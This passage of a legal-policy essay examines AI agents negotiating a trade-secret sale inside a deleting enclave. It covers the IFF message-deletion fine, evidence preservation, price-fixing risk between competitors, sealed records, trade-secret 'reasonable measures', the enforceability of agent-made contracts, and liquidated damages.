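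In June 2024, the European Commission's *Commission fines International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million for deleting WhatsApp messages* (2024) announced the Commission's first fine for deleting messages from a social media app on a phone. When the Commission inspected the fragrance maker, known as IFF, in March 2023, a senior employee who had learned of the inspection deleted messages exchanged with a competitor. IFF (2024) says the employee acted against explicit instructions from its legal department, but the company still had to pay.

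The fine could have reached about €106 million, because the European Commission can demand up to 1% of turnover for obstruction. The Commission set it at 0.3% and halved that because IFF had admitted the facts immediately and helped recover the messages. An enclave that had destroyed its keys would have made recovery impossible. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024) describes a duty to cooperate actively during inspections. The case doesn't show that it is illegal to use a program that deletes messages when no inspection is expected.

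For the chemist's sale, deletion is probably lawful as long as neither side expects a lawsuit or investigation to which the talks are relevant. The manufacturer could argue that he has nothing to preserve because he never controlled the data in the enclave. An opponent would answer that he chose the program that deleted it, and the question seems unsettled. Both principals should check for preservation duties before the session starts. A button that suspends deletion once a lawsuit begins would be dangerous, because the manufacturer could arrange a lawsuit to preserve the chemist's notes.

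The conflict is most serious between competitors. Suppose the manufacturer and his main rival send agents into an enclave to discuss buying the process together, which may be legal. The agents could also agree on the prices the two firms will charge customers, which is illegal however they do it. The program would then erase the conversation that investigators need to see. Keeping people from seeing the data is no defense. In 2024, the Justice Department sued RealPage over software that used competing landlords' confidential data to recommend rents, even though the landlords didn't have to show the data to each other.

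Deletion could also help an innocent company. EU courts presume that a company that exchanges information with a competitor and stays in the market uses what it learned, unless the company proves otherwise. After failed talks in an enclave, the company could try to prove that it learned nothing. But because the transcript would be gone, a regulator would have to rely on the review of the program and trust that the hardware was sound.

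### What a sealed record would do to the promise of deletion

The enclave could encrypt the transcript and split the key among, say, each side's law firm and a retired judge, so that any two of them can open it. They would open it only on a court's order and would destroy their pieces of the key after five years. The trade-secret statute already provides for something similar when a court seizes stolen secrets. The court keeps the material in its custody, can order it encrypted, and can appoint an expert under an NDA to sort through it.

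The promise to the chemist then changes from "the program deletes your process" to "nobody will open the file without a court order for five years, and after that the key holders will destroy the key". The manufacturer's lawyers and the retired judge could break that promise together. A rival who sued the manufacturer over something else could ask the court to open the record. Courts can restrict who reads such material, but the people who read it will remember it.

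The program could expose less by keeping the offers and the agreed terms but replacing the chemist's notes with a fingerprint. She has the original notes, so in a later dispute she could produce them and prove that her agent submitted them. The fingerprint should include a random number, since otherwise the manufacturer could test guesses against it. But the agents will also discuss the process while they bargain, and software meant to remove those passages will sometimes miss one. If the program deletes the whole conversation to be safe, it also deletes any discussion of customers' prices.

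The rules could instead depend on who is negotiating. An independent inventor and a manufacturer could have full deletion, while direct competitors would have to accept a sealed record and have a competition lawyer approve the agents' instructions. The stricter rules would then apply where regulators have the most reason to worry. However, the best buyer for an invention is often a firm in the same industry, and a start-up that already sells a product would face the stricter rules when negotiating with such a buyer.

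### Does an enclave count as a reasonable measure?

Information is a trade secret in the US only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The European Union's directive similarly requires reasonable steps under the circumstances. An enclave should help the chemist meet this test, because she can show that she checked the program before sending her notes and let nobody read them. A later break-in needn't count against her. Winston & Strawn's *EU Trade Secrets Directive* describes a case where the owner met the standard despite a security breach, and concludes that the law requires reasonable effort, not success.

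It could still hurt her case if she accepted a server on the manufacturer's premises or firmware with a published flaw, because his lawyers would argue that she knew the risk. After the recent attacks on enclave hardware, a court may not be satisfied merely because she used an enclave. No court seems to have ruled on this yet. Almeling and colleagues found that confidentiality agreements were among the most important measures in the cases they studied, and signing one is little trouble for the chemist. The agreement also establishes that the manufacturer had a duty to her, which she would otherwise have to prove from the circumstances.

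### Is the agent's acceptance binding?

The sale is useful to the chemist only if the manufacturer has to honor it. Most US states have adopted a 1999 uniform law that lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A federal law from 2000 has a similar rule, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. So the manufacturer probably can't escape a $6 million purchase just because a program agreed to it. The manufacturer has a better argument if the employee who set up the agent had no authority to spend that much.

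Mistakes are harder to deal with when AI agents negotiate than when people do. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld trades between computer programs at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had known of the other's mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. That works for a program with fixed rules, but nobody writes a language model's individual decisions in advance. And if the enclave deletes the conversation, a chemist whose agent sold for far too little can't show that the manufacturer's agent misled it.

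Final approval by the principals would prevent such accidents, but a buyer who can reject any deal can also probe the chemist's secret without risk. A better compromise is for both principals to sign a contract beforehand that makes any agreement within stated limits binding. For the chemist and the manufacturer, the limits would be a price that passes both sides' checks in the code and terms that their lawyers have already approved.

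### An enclave for the talks and a contract for the rest

The same contract can cover what the enclave can't by having the manufacturer promise that neither he nor anyone acting for him will try to extract information from the session or use anything that leaks from it. The parties can fix the compensation in advance, at perhaps $10 million, so that the chemist has to prove a breach but not her loss. US courts enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable forecast of the harm and not a punishment. An honest manufacturer should find the promise about the session easier to make than an ordinary NDA, because he doesn't have to police what his staff remember.

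The contract states which plants may use the process after a sale, whether the manufacturer may resell it, and whether the chemist may sell it to anyone else. It also gives her the right to inspect the manufacturer's records and names the court or arbitrator for disputes. The agents can bargain over some of these terms, but only by choosing among versions the lawyers have written, so that neither can invent a clause that nobody knows how to enforce.

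That leaves a break-in by an outsider, for which the manufacturer may not be to blame. The chemist could ask the cloud company to accept more liability than its standard terms provide, or she could buy insurance. If one session in a thousand leaked and the policy paid $6 million, a fair premium for each session would be $6,000 plus the insurer's costs. But nobody knows the real rate, and an insurer would find it as hard as the chemist would to tell whether a leak had occurred.
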